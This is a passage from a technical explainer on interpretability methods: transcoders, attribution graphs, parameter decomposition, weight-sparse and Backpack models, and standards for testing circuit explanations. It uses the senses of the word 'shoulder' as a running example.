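These connections are hard to measure with SAEs because MLP blocks lie between one feature and the next. A typical SAE feature is a mixture of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). The pain feature's effect on a later feature therefore depends on what else is active in the block.

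They used transcoders instead. A transcoder takes an MLP block's input x and learns to predict the block's output:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec.

This looks like an SAE, but ŷ approximates what the block adds to the residual stream rather than x itself. Each feature has a single nonlinearity and writes a fixed direction to the stream, so a later feature can read it with a dot product. On models with 120 million to 1.4 billion weights, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

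In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. They trained these for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. The largest for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

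Replacing all the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The best one for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases. These cases were harder than average because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Small errors in early layers still disturb the input to later layers and build up.

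To study a single prompt, they therefore correct the replacement model. At every layer and token, they add an error node, which is the difference between the block's true output and the transcoder's prediction. They also fix the attention shares and normalisation factors at the values the original model computed for that prompt. These corrections guarantee that the replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way.

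### From features to a graph

With those parts fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum. An active feature s contributes to a later feature t the amount

c(s, t) = a(s) · w(s, t),

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s, t) adds up every route from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the pain feature has an activation of 2 at "painful". An attention head at "shoulder" puts 0.7 of its attention on "painful", and the vector it copies has a match of 0.5 with the body-part feature's input direction. The pain feature therefore contributes 2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.7 to the body-part feature. If the token "shoulder" contributes 0.6 and the error nodes contribute 0.2, the body-part feature receives 1.5 in total.

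Suppose this feature is active only when its input exceeds 1. "Painful" supplies only 47% of the input, but without it the feature would receive 0.8 and stay off. The contributions describe how the input added up on one prompt, which is different from what would happen if one of them were missing.

An attribution graph has a node for each active feature, input token, error node and likely next token, and these contributions are its edges. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues divide the size of each edge by the total for all edges into the same node. This gives a matrix S of shares, and they add up paths of every length:

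B = S + S² + S³ + ...

In the example, the pain feature supplies 0.47 of the input to the body-part feature. If the body-part feature supplies half of the input to "body", and the pain feature supplies 0.1 of it directly, the pain feature's total influence on "body" is 0.47 × 0.5 + 0.1, or about 0.33. Pruning keeps the most influential nodes, by default enough to cover 80% of the influence. For one prompt about an acronym, the 80% threshold left 55 nodes and a 95% threshold left 236.

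A researcher then labels the remaining features, much as one labels SAE entries, and groups those with similar roles on this prompt into "supernodes".

The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researcher turns off a group of features in the original model, or pushes them to negative values, and checks whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, the influence computed from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the later feature of turning off the earlier one. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later. The case-study tests are also somewhat generous, because Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

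### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether the model works out the state first or has simply learned that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". This is similar to the question about "shoulder". Here, "Dallas" is the clue and Texas is the intermediate step that the model may or may not take.

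Their graph contains both routes. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group that makes the names of capitals in general more likely. Together, the "Texas" features and this group make "Austin" more likely. Direct positive edges also connect "Dallas" to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups of features before measuring the effects of any changes. When they inhibited the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" group weakened, but the group for capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened the group for capitals and had little effect on "Texas". When they inhibited the group for capitals itself, the model continued with words that were not capitals.

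For the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features. When they inhibited "Texas" and activated "California" in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". A general disruption of the model would be very unlikely to produce that particular city. But this test doesn't show how much of the score for "Austin" normally comes through "Texas" and how much comes directly from "Dallas", since a strong enough "California" signal could overpower the direct route.

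The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published come from these successes, and they warn that even these examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

### A graph for "shoulder"

Nobody appears to have published an attribution graph for an ambiguous word in a language model. Scott and colleagues mention such graphs but say nobody had yet used them to study whether a word's late-layer vectors still reveal its sense.

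The closest case seems to be "bat" in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], whose features Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced in *DifFRACT*. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", they found five features active on the words "baseball bat" and five context features associated with words like "batter" and "glove". They suppressed each set on 16 prompts with three images each, and annotators judged the images without knowing which set had been suppressed. Without the context features, 87.5% of the images still showed the object's shape but not its identity. Without the features for the words "baseball bat", the object disappeared or turned into something else in 45.8% of the images.

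This doesn't explain how the generator chooses between the two kinds of bat. Without its baseball context, the bat became a plain wooden stick, whereas a change of sense would have turned it into an animal. FLUX also receives its prompt through a separate text encoder, T5, which uses context on both sides of a word. The sense may therefore be settled before the prompt reaches the part of the system that Mazur and colleagues traced.

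For the pain and road sentences, we can at least work out what each procedure should produce. The graphs below are hypothetical.

| Procedure | Main path in the pain sentence | Main path in the road sentence | Change that should turn "road" into "body" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense settled at the word | "painful" + "shoulder" → body part, at "shoulder" → "body" | "gravel" + "shoulder" → roadside, at "shoulder" → "road" | Swap the sense features at "shoulder" |
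| Topic | all content words → medical text, at the final "the" → "body" | all content words → text about roads, at the final "the" → "road" | Swap the topic features at the final "the" |
| Shortcut | "painful" → "body" | "gravel" → "road" | Swap the clue features, even with every feature at "shoulder" held fixed |
| Words combined at the end | "painful" + "shoulder" → body part, at the final "the" → "body" | "gravel" + "shoulder" → roadside, at the final "the" → "road" | Swap the sense features at the final "the" |

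In every row, the words "which is part of the" would probably also activate a group for naming some larger whole, much as "capital" activates a group for naming capitals.

A real graph would probably combine several rows. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms on almost every prompt they studied. They also report that models often store important information at punctuation, so the comma after "shoulder" might store the word's sense. In many of their graphs, earlier tokens have nodes only in early layers, while the last token has nodes in all of them. This suggests that the model fetches information in its early layers and does much of its computation at the last token. If "shoulder" follows this pattern, the model must either determine the sense in its early layers or combine the words at the final "the".

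The tools for making the missing graph are free. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for open models, and Neuronpedia runs a version in the browser. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which can handle models with up to 14 billion weights and needs only one prompt. The library normally traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability.

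It can also trace back from a difference between two scores, which would suit this problem better. A graph for "body" alone would include every feature that raises "body" and "road" equally, such as one indicating that a noun comes next. In a graph for D, the score difference used in patching, the effects of such features cancel, leaving mostly the features that separate the two answers.

### Why the head attended to "painful"

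In the invented example, the head at "shoulder" puts 0.7 of its attention on "painful". The graph treats that number as given, so it shows what the head carried from "painful" to "shoulder" but not why the head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues say that this omission makes their graphs essentially useless for many prompts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer "B" to a feature that is active on correct options, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

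Fixed attention may do little harm at "shoulder". "Painful" and "gravel" both come right before the noun, so a head that always attends to the previous word would pick up either one. Fixed attention could matter more at the final "the", where some head has to pick out "shoulder" or the clue from ten earlier tokens.

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention as well. The basic idea follows from the formula for attention scores. If the vector at "shoulder" is a sum of features gᵢ and the vector at "painful" is a sum of features hⱼ, then, leaving normalisation aside,

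score = Σ (W_Q gᵢ) · (W_K hⱼ) / √d, with the sum over all pairs i, j.

Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the attention. The largest term could show whether a head connects any noun with its adjective or specialises in ambiguous nouns. In a general head, it would pair a feature for nouns with one for adjectives. In a specialised head, it would involve a feature that is active on "shoulder" and "bat" but not on "elbow".

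Attention is difficult to trace because there are so many pairs of features. With about a hundred active features at each of the two words, a single attention score in one head has about 10,000 terms, and the reason for attending may be spread over several heads. Neuronpedia now also offers a tool from the research group OpenMOSS that includes attention in its graphs.

### What the transcoders get wrong

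Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much this limits tracing. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the input tokens. The completeness score, which gives partial credit for incomplete paths, is the share of each node's input that comes from something other than error nodes, averaged with more weight on influential nodes.

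| Transcoders for the 18-layer model, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Even with the better kind, about 39% of the influence starts at error nodes before any pruning. The share can be much higher on unusual text. When someone hid a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from.

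The errors probably won't affect the two senses of "shoulder" equally. As with an SAE, the road sense may be too rare in the training text to get a feature of its own, and the information that distinguishes it would end up in an error node at "shoulder". The graph for the road sentence might then seem to show a direct path from "gravel" to "road", because the step in between has no readable node.

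In the image generator, the losses depended on what Mazur and colleagues traced. In pruned graphs for text features, earlier features accounted for 84% of the input being explained. For image features, they accounted for 46%, and error nodes accounted for another 30%.

Cross-layer transcoders can also put a step in the wrong layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row, while the cross-layer version showed them only in layer 1. The shorter path is much easier to follow, but if a model strengthens the body sense of "shoulder" gradually over ten layers, a cross-layer graph might show it as complete in the first. Patching the original model layer by layer, as Scott and colleagues did, is a better way to find out which layers a step happens in.

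*ADAG* (2026) avoids reconstruction errors by building its graphs from the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. It uses a method from Arora and colleagues to build the graphs, then groups and describes the neurons automatically. An MLP block's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons add, so the graphs need no error nodes, although the method still treats the nonlinear steps as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons much harder to interpret than transcoder features, but they selected neurons by how active they were, while *ADAG* selects them by how much they contribute to the output.

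### One prompt at a time

We can't tell from a graph of the pain sentence whether the model processes "He rubbed his dislocated shoulder" in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, because each covered only some of the contexts. Similarly, "painful shoulder" and "dislocated shoulder" might activate different body-part features, so that two graphs of the same mechanism have no nodes in common.

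Some connections between transcoder features are the same for every prompt. If one feature writes the direction u to the stream and another reads the direction v, the dot product u · v measures a fixed connection between them, called a virtual weight. But with millions of features, many pairs have a large virtual weight by chance and are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming games, many had no clear relation to games.

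They had more success with a narrow task. They ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked only at the features active on them, and most of the remaining connections made sense. One could do the same with several thousand sentences about shoulders. But virtual weights cover only connections within one token position, so this method would leave out the step where an attention head carries "painful" to "shoulder".

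*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces back from the concept that a linear probe detects rather than from the next token. One could train a probe on many sentences to separate the two senses at "shoulder", then trace what feeds into the probe's direction in each sentence and compare the graphs. Even if the sentences activated different features, all the graphs would have the same end point.

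Graphs also leave out inactive features, which can be important. Lindsey and colleagues found that a group of features for being unable to answer a question is active by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that features for well-known names switch it off. "Shoulder" could work the same way, with the body sense active by default and "gravel" suppressing it. The graph of the road sentence would then omit the suppressed body-part feature. Comparing it with the graph of the pain sentence would reveal the missing feature, and one could then add it to the road graph by hand.

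Mazur and colleagues found a feature in the image generator that is active on the word "dog" and suppresses features for cats. Inverting this feature alone turned a dog into a cat in none of 36 images, and suppressing the dog features alone did so in 2.8%. Doing both, with smaller changes to each, produced a cat in 36.1%. If "gravel" suppresses the body sense, weakening the road features alone might not be enough to make the model predict "body".

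### The time a graph takes

According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in a good graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting the tests. That is faster than starting a research project for each question. But if only a quarter of prompts give a satisfying result, and the failures take as long as the successes, each useful explanation takes four to eight hours. Comparing 50 sentences about shoulders would take 50 to 100 hours before any testing.

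Much of this time goes into labelling and grouping features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to form the groups automatically. According to the project's LessWrong post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, the evidence is limited to short factual prompts on the small model Gemma-2-2B.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to annotate the graphs and tests them on 15 reference graphs by Hanna and colleagues. The method already produces useful annotations, but it ignores each feature's layer and token position and the connections between features. That would be a serious drawback for "shoulder", because a body-part feature at "shoulder" and another at the final "the" could end up in the same group. The first suggests that the model determines the sense at the word itself, and the second that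 it does so only at the end.

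## Can the weights be divided into readable parts, or trained to be readable?

Probes, SAEs and attribution graphs describe activations on particular texts, but what the model has learned about "shoulder" is stored in its weights, which stay the same from text to text. A readable description of the weights would therefore apply to every sentence. Some researchers try to produce one by dividing a trained model's weights into parts, while others train models whose weights are easier to read.

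### Writing the weights as a sum

One can write any weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices,

W = P₁ + P₂ + ... + P_C,

in infinitely many ways. The hope is that one of these sums separates the model's mechanisms, so that a component for closing brackets, for example, does nothing in a sentence about shoulders.

The simplest component has the form u vᵀ, where u and v are vectors. Given an input x, it computes the number v · x and adds that multiple of u to the output, so it reads one direction and writes one direction. Such a matrix has rank one, and the rank of any matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it.

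*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that each cover the whole network and must add up to the original weights. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component influences the output. It then trains the few most influential components to reproduce that output without the others, and penalises components of high rank.

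This takes a great deal of memory, because each component is as large as the model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) therefore uses rank-one pieces of single matrices and leaves working out which pieces belong together for later. In a matrix that connects 768 coordinates to 3,072 neurons, each piece needs 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million.

The stochastic version also replaces the gradients with ablation. For each input, a trained function gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1. The method multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the model's output. A piece with importance 1 therefore always stays on, while a piece with importance 0 can be set anywhere from off to on, and the output should stay the same. A further penalty keeps the importances low, so that each input needs few pieces.

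Random settings reveal pieces that only seem unused. Suppose that in the road sentence one piece raises the score of "body" relative to "road" by 3 points and another lowers it by 3. Switching both off leaves the relative score unchanged, so a method that always switched off all the supposedly unused pieces together could fail to detect that these two are in use. Random settings will usually weaken one more than the other, which changes the score.

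Researchers first tried these methods on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) used a related method to split such a network into ten parts. Each part corresponded closely to one input, and the coefficients calculated from the parts matched the true ones well (r² = 0.92).

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a complication that arises with language. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more for what comes next. If the method calculates a piece's importance only from the vector at one position, it may have to give both occurrences the same score. The paper therefore makes importance depend on the position in the text.

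### A language model in 10,000 pieces

The largest language model that anyone appears to have decomposed as a whole has four layers and 67 million weights, about half as many as GPT-2 Small. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into rank-one pieces, leaving out the lookup table and the output matrix. They trained the pieces so that the output would hold up under both random settings of the "unimportant" pieces and the most damaging settings an optimiser could find.

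They allowed 38,912 pieces, but only about 10,000 were ever important. An average token needed 205 of these, or 2.1%. When they repeated the decomposition with half to four times as many pieces allowed, the number in use hardly changed. Transcoders, by contrast, split their features further when allowed more of them. So whether the two senses of "shoulder" get separate pieces should depend less on the size of the dictionary than it does with an SAE.

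The decomposition is still a rough copy of the model. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The "unimportant" pieces also affect the predictions. After 20 steps of searching for harmful settings of these pieces, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, and the predictions no longer resembled the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that full robustness would be too strict a demand, because an optimiser can add up many individually harmless bits of noise, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

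A test on closing brackets shows that a weaker check of a decomposition can miss a step the model needs. After "< u , v", the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the output of the second layer's attention at "v" reduced this to 0.015. In the decomposition, under the weaker check, which switches off all the unimportant pieces, the same removal left the probability at almost 1. Under the stricter check, which gives those pieces their most harmful settings, it fell to 0.021, close to the real model's result.

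### What a component for "shoulder" would have to do

Suppose three coordinates of the vector x at the noun stand for the word "shoulder", a body clue and a road clue. Then x is (1, 1, 0) for "painful shoulder", (1, 0, 1) for "gravel shoulder" and (0, 1, 0) for "painful elbow". A piece of an MLP block's input matrix with v = (1, 1, 0) would give a neuron inputs of 2, 1 and 1, respectively. If the neuron receives no other input and is active only above 1.5, it responds only to the painful shoulder. In the other two cases, removing some or all of the piece would not change the neuron's output, so the piece's importance would be 0 even though v · x is 1.

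A second piece, in the block's output matrix, would have to turn the neuron's activation into a direction that later layers treat as "body part". Other pieces, in the attention layers, would have to bring the clue from "painful". The same pieces should also be important for "dislocated shoulder", and removing them when the model processes the pain sentence should lower the score of "body".

Bushnaq and colleagues' method for grouping pieces would probably not put all of these in one group, because it considers only which pieces are important at the same token position. The pieces that supply the key and value act at "painful", and the rest act at "shoulder".

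The attention part might not be specific to ambiguous nouns. Bushnaq and colleagues found one query piece and one key piece in the second layer that together direct attention to recent tokens across several heads. Both are important at more than 96% of positions. They would connect "elbow" with "painful" just as they connect "shoulder" with it. This adds to the suspicion that the heads Rivière and Trott found in Pythia serve nouns in general.

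For the MLP part, the closest published parallel concerns emoticons. Six pieces in the third layer are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, but hardly at all on the same character elsewhere. Their activity depends on context as well as the token, as the sense of "shoulder" does. When Bushnaq and colleagues changed the writing direction of one piece to favour the letter "o", the model began to predict surprised faces. But they chose this example because it looked easy, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples changed the emoticons with fewer side effects.

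Researchers have so far decomposed only parts of larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, compared methods on one matrix each from GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. In GPT-2 Small, they also connected pieces from attention heads in different layers into a circuit for the name-completion task with John and Mary. Their method links each piece to an entry in an SAE-like dictionary, and the piece is on exactly when that entry is active. When a language model judged the pieces from Gemma, it picked out an unrelated example 62% of the time. With pieces from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it did so 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

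Cao and colleagues, who made that comparison, developed the competing method. They also dropped the requirements that the pieces add up to the original matrix and that the unimportant ones be removable in any combination. Their pieces only have to imitate the matrix's output on real text. They point out that a transcoder is a special case of their approach, so their approach shares some of a transcoder's weaknesses as an explanation of the original weights.

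### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary model, a neuron can take input from every coordinate of the residual stream, so training can easily spread one concept over many coordinates. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this by allowing each neuron only a few connections. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

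They then wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept the average loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

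The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (neurons and single channels) and 9 connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. These parts have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a person can check nearly everything that affects them.

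Another task resembles the "shoulder" problem more closely. A program assigns either a set or an empty string to a variable called "current", and the model later has to continue with ".add" or "+=". The name is the same in both cases, and an earlier clue shows what it refers to. Gao and colleagues believe that one head labels the clue by copying the name "current" into the vector there, and that when the name comes up again, a second head uses it to find the clue and copies the clue's information to the last position.

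A model can't do this in the pain sentence, because "painful" comes before "shoulder" and can't receive anything from it. But in "The shoulder was gravel, and it is part of the", the model could label the clue and look it up at the end.

Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each explanation took about a day. They used one of the explanations to predict a new error. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all earlier tokens, so a very long list should weaken the signal. As predicted, the model closed very long nested lists with too few brackets.

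Some single weights can be readable too. We could say nothing about the purpose of a single weight in GPT-2, such as the invented -0.03 at coordinate 412. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested weights one at a time in OpenAI's sparse model and in one trained on simple stories. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an interpretable function, far more than in ordinary models.

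Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as an ordinary model of similar ability. In a model of fixed size, reducing the number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. But keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was difficult in 2025, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that it still is.

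### Several vectors for every word

The Backpack, an architecture that Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Backpack Language Models*, seems made for words like "shoulder". Each word in its vocabulary has several fixed vectors, usually 16, called sense vectors. To predict the next token, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far:

o = Σ α(l, j) · C(xⱼ, l), with the sum over all positions j and senses l.

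Here C(xⱼ, l) is sense vector l of the word at position j, and α(l, j) is its weight in this context. The model multiplies o by the output matrix to score every token. Each score is a sum, so we can calculate exactly how much each sense vector of each word adds to the score of "body" or "road".

The weights α are positive, and for each l they sum to one over the words in the context, not over the senses of one word, so the weights of the two vectors for "shoulder" need not add up to one. The table shows an invented Backpack with two vectors per word, at the final "the". D is again the score of "body" minus the score of "road", and unlisted words don't affect it.

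| Vector | Effect on D at full weight | Weight, pain sentence | Adds to D | Weight, road sentence | Adds to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "shoulder", first | 8 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "shoulder", second | -8 | 0.1 | -0.8 | 0.5 | -4.0 |
| "painful", first | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | | |
| "gravel", second | -3 | | | 0.2 | -0.6 |
| Total | | | 3.8 | | -3.8 |

In the pain sentence, 3.2 of the 3.8 points come from "shoulder" and 0.6 directly from "painful". Estimating this split in an ordinary transformer requires patching or a graph.

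However, the table doesn't show why the first vector for "shoulder" has a weight of 0.5 after "painful" and 0.1 after "gravel". Choosing these values disambiguates the word, and the Backpack leaves that step to an ordinary transformer, which had 124 million weights in the largest version. This transformer is hard to read for all the same reasons as GPT-2.

The learned vectors represent different ways in which a word helps to predict other words, and Hewitt and colleagues say that these don't match dictionary senses. One vector for "science" makes "fiction" more likely, and another makes "settled" more likely. Vectors with the same number tend to have the same function for many words. Vector 3 often predicts what comes right after a word ("cutter" after "pizza"), while vector 12 makes related words more likely ("delicious" for "tasty"). For "shoulder", vector 3 might make "blade" and "pads"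 more likely, and vector 12 might do the same for words related to both arms and roadsides.

The vectors are useful for editing a model. For many professions, vector 10 encodes a gender stereotype. After sentences about such professions, the more likely of "he" and "she" was on average 4.34 times as probable as the other, and removing vector 10 lowered this ratio to 2.88. However, a Backpack with 170 million weights predicted text only about as well as a transformer with 124 million.

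Later researchers adapted the design to other languages, starting with *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023), and used it for model editing. The weights were still always positive, so a sense that didn't fit the context could get almost no weight, but not a negative one. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights by subtracting one set of attention shares from another. In a financial context, its model gave the river sense of "bank" a weight of -0.50. In the invented table, the second vector for "shoulder" has a weight of 0.1 in the pain sentence, which subtracts 0.8 points from D. A weight of -0.1 would add 0.8 points instead.

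With about 70 million weights each, the original Backpack had a perplexity of 24.6, the new one 23.5 and an ordinary transformer 21.1. Skianis and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to depth, because the sense vectors use up weights that could have gone into six more layers. A transformer without those layers scored 23.4, so adding up fixed vectors raises perplexity only slightly by itself. But negative weights did not help on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so one striking result for "bank" doesn't show that the model separates word senses better in general.

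### Whose "shoulder" gets explained?

Parameter decomposition is the only one of these approaches that starts from an existing model. If the pieces add up to the original weights and the unimportant ones can really be removed, explaining the pieces explains that model. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues comes closest to this, but for a model far smaller than the ones people use.

A sparse model is a different model from the start, so the way it uses a clue may not carry over to an ordinary model. Ordinary models of similar ability also closed too few brackets when lists were very long, and both kinds of model predicted largely the same tokens poorly. But different algorithms can easily make the same mistakes, so these similarities don't show that the two kinds work the same way.

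Gao and colleagues tried to link sparse and ordinary models more closely by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing ordinary model. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the ordinary model represents and uses the same distinctions, but they don't show that it computes them through the same connections.

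Making an existing model sparse doesn't guarantee that its circuits will match the original's either. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that simplifies a model's attention while preserving its performance. In GPT-2, the circuits before and after this training overlapped by only 40 to 50%. The training is meant to reorganise the computation into something simpler, so this isn't considered a failure in the paper. But someone who found a circuit for "shoulder" in the sparse version would still have to test it in the original GPT-2.

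The Backpack offers even less insight into ordinary models, which have no fixed list of vectors for each word. Skianis and colleagues tried to derive sense vectors from the attention heads of a trained transformer, but those vectors did worse than a Backpack's own on every word-meaning benchmark in the study.

Using the readable model itself avoids these problems, because the explanation then describes the model in use. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to replace the most capable models this way with their method. They suggest instead training a bridged sparse model on a narrow set of texts, which would need less computation. For example, one could train it on a few thousand sentences about ambiguous words, look for a neuron that separates the two senses of "shoulder", change its activation, and check through the bridge whether the larger model switches from "road" to "body".

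## How can a correct explanation be told from a plausible one?

Suppose a team has found a circuit for the pain and road sentences. An attention head copies the clue to "shoulder", an MLP block there combines the two words into a sense, and a later head carries the sense to the final "the". This explanation is plausible, partly because a programmer might have designed the circuit that way, but it could still be wrong. Sparse autoencoders produce believable features even for models with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such results to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found activity in its brain that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures.

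### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed three standards for circuits in their study of how GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about John and Mary.

A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the whole model when nothing else is allowed to help. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, measure this as

f = (m(C) - m(∅)) / (m(M) - m(∅)),

where m is a difference between two scores, such as D for "body" and "road". For the pain sentence, m(M) is the value in the whole model. For m(C), researchers replace everything outside the circuit with activations from the road sentence, and for m(∅) they replace everything. If these values are 3, 2.5 and -2, then f is 4.5/5, or 0.9. A much lower value would mean that the circuit is missing something the model uses.

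A value of f above 1 is also a fault. If the circuit omits a head that normally lowers D by 1 point, D could reach 4 instead of 3, making f 1.2. The circuit would then predict "body" better than the model does, but it would explain the model less well because it is missing that head.

The result depends on which connections the test keeps. Many tests keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even though the circuit may include only one of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. For "shoulder", a proposed circuit might have a head pass the clue to one particular MLP block. If the test also keeps that head's connections to all later components, the circuit could score highly even if the proposed connection does nothing.

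Completeness concerns what the circuit leaves out. For every group K of its parts, the circuit without K should behave like the whole model without K:

m(C without K) ≈ m(M without K).

Suppose heads A and B both carry the clue, and D is 3 if at least one of them works and -2 if neither does. A circuit with only head A is perfectly faithful, because its D is also 3. But removing A lowers D to -2 in the circuit and leaves it at 3 in the model, where B still works. This gap of 5 points shows that the circuit is missing a backup. Nobody can check every group of parts in a large circuit this way, since even 20 parts form about a million groups.

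The whole model is perfectly faithful and complete, so without a further standard it would be the best explanation. Minimality therefore requires every part to matter. For each part v, there must be some group K such that removing v in addition to K changes m noticeably. Head B passes because removing it changes m noticeably once A is gone. A head that only tracks commas and never affects D would fail, which would show that the circuit includes unnecessary parts.

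### Predictions made in advance

All three standards can be met on the sentences that researchers used to find the circuit, so a harder test is to write down what should happen in unfamiliar cases and only then run the model. The predictions should cover the activations as well as the next word. These are predictions for the hypothetical circuit, not results:

| New sentence | What the circuit should do | What a failure would suggest |
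|---|---|---|
| He checked the hard shoulder, which is part of the | Activate the roadside feature at "shoulder" and predict "road" | The circuit covers only clues that suggest roads by themselves, as "gravel" does |
| The shoulder season is part of the | Predict "year", even with a roadside vector copied in at "shoulder" | The sense at "shoulder" still affects the answer after "season" has overridden it |
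| They made her shoulder the blame, which is part of the | Leave both sense features off at "shoulder" | The features respond to the word itself |
| Paramedics treated the surgeon's painful shoulder on the gravel shoulder, which is part of the | Predict "road", and switch to "body" only if someone swaps the sense at the second "shoulder" | The topic contributes, or the final "the" takes its information from the wrong shoulder |

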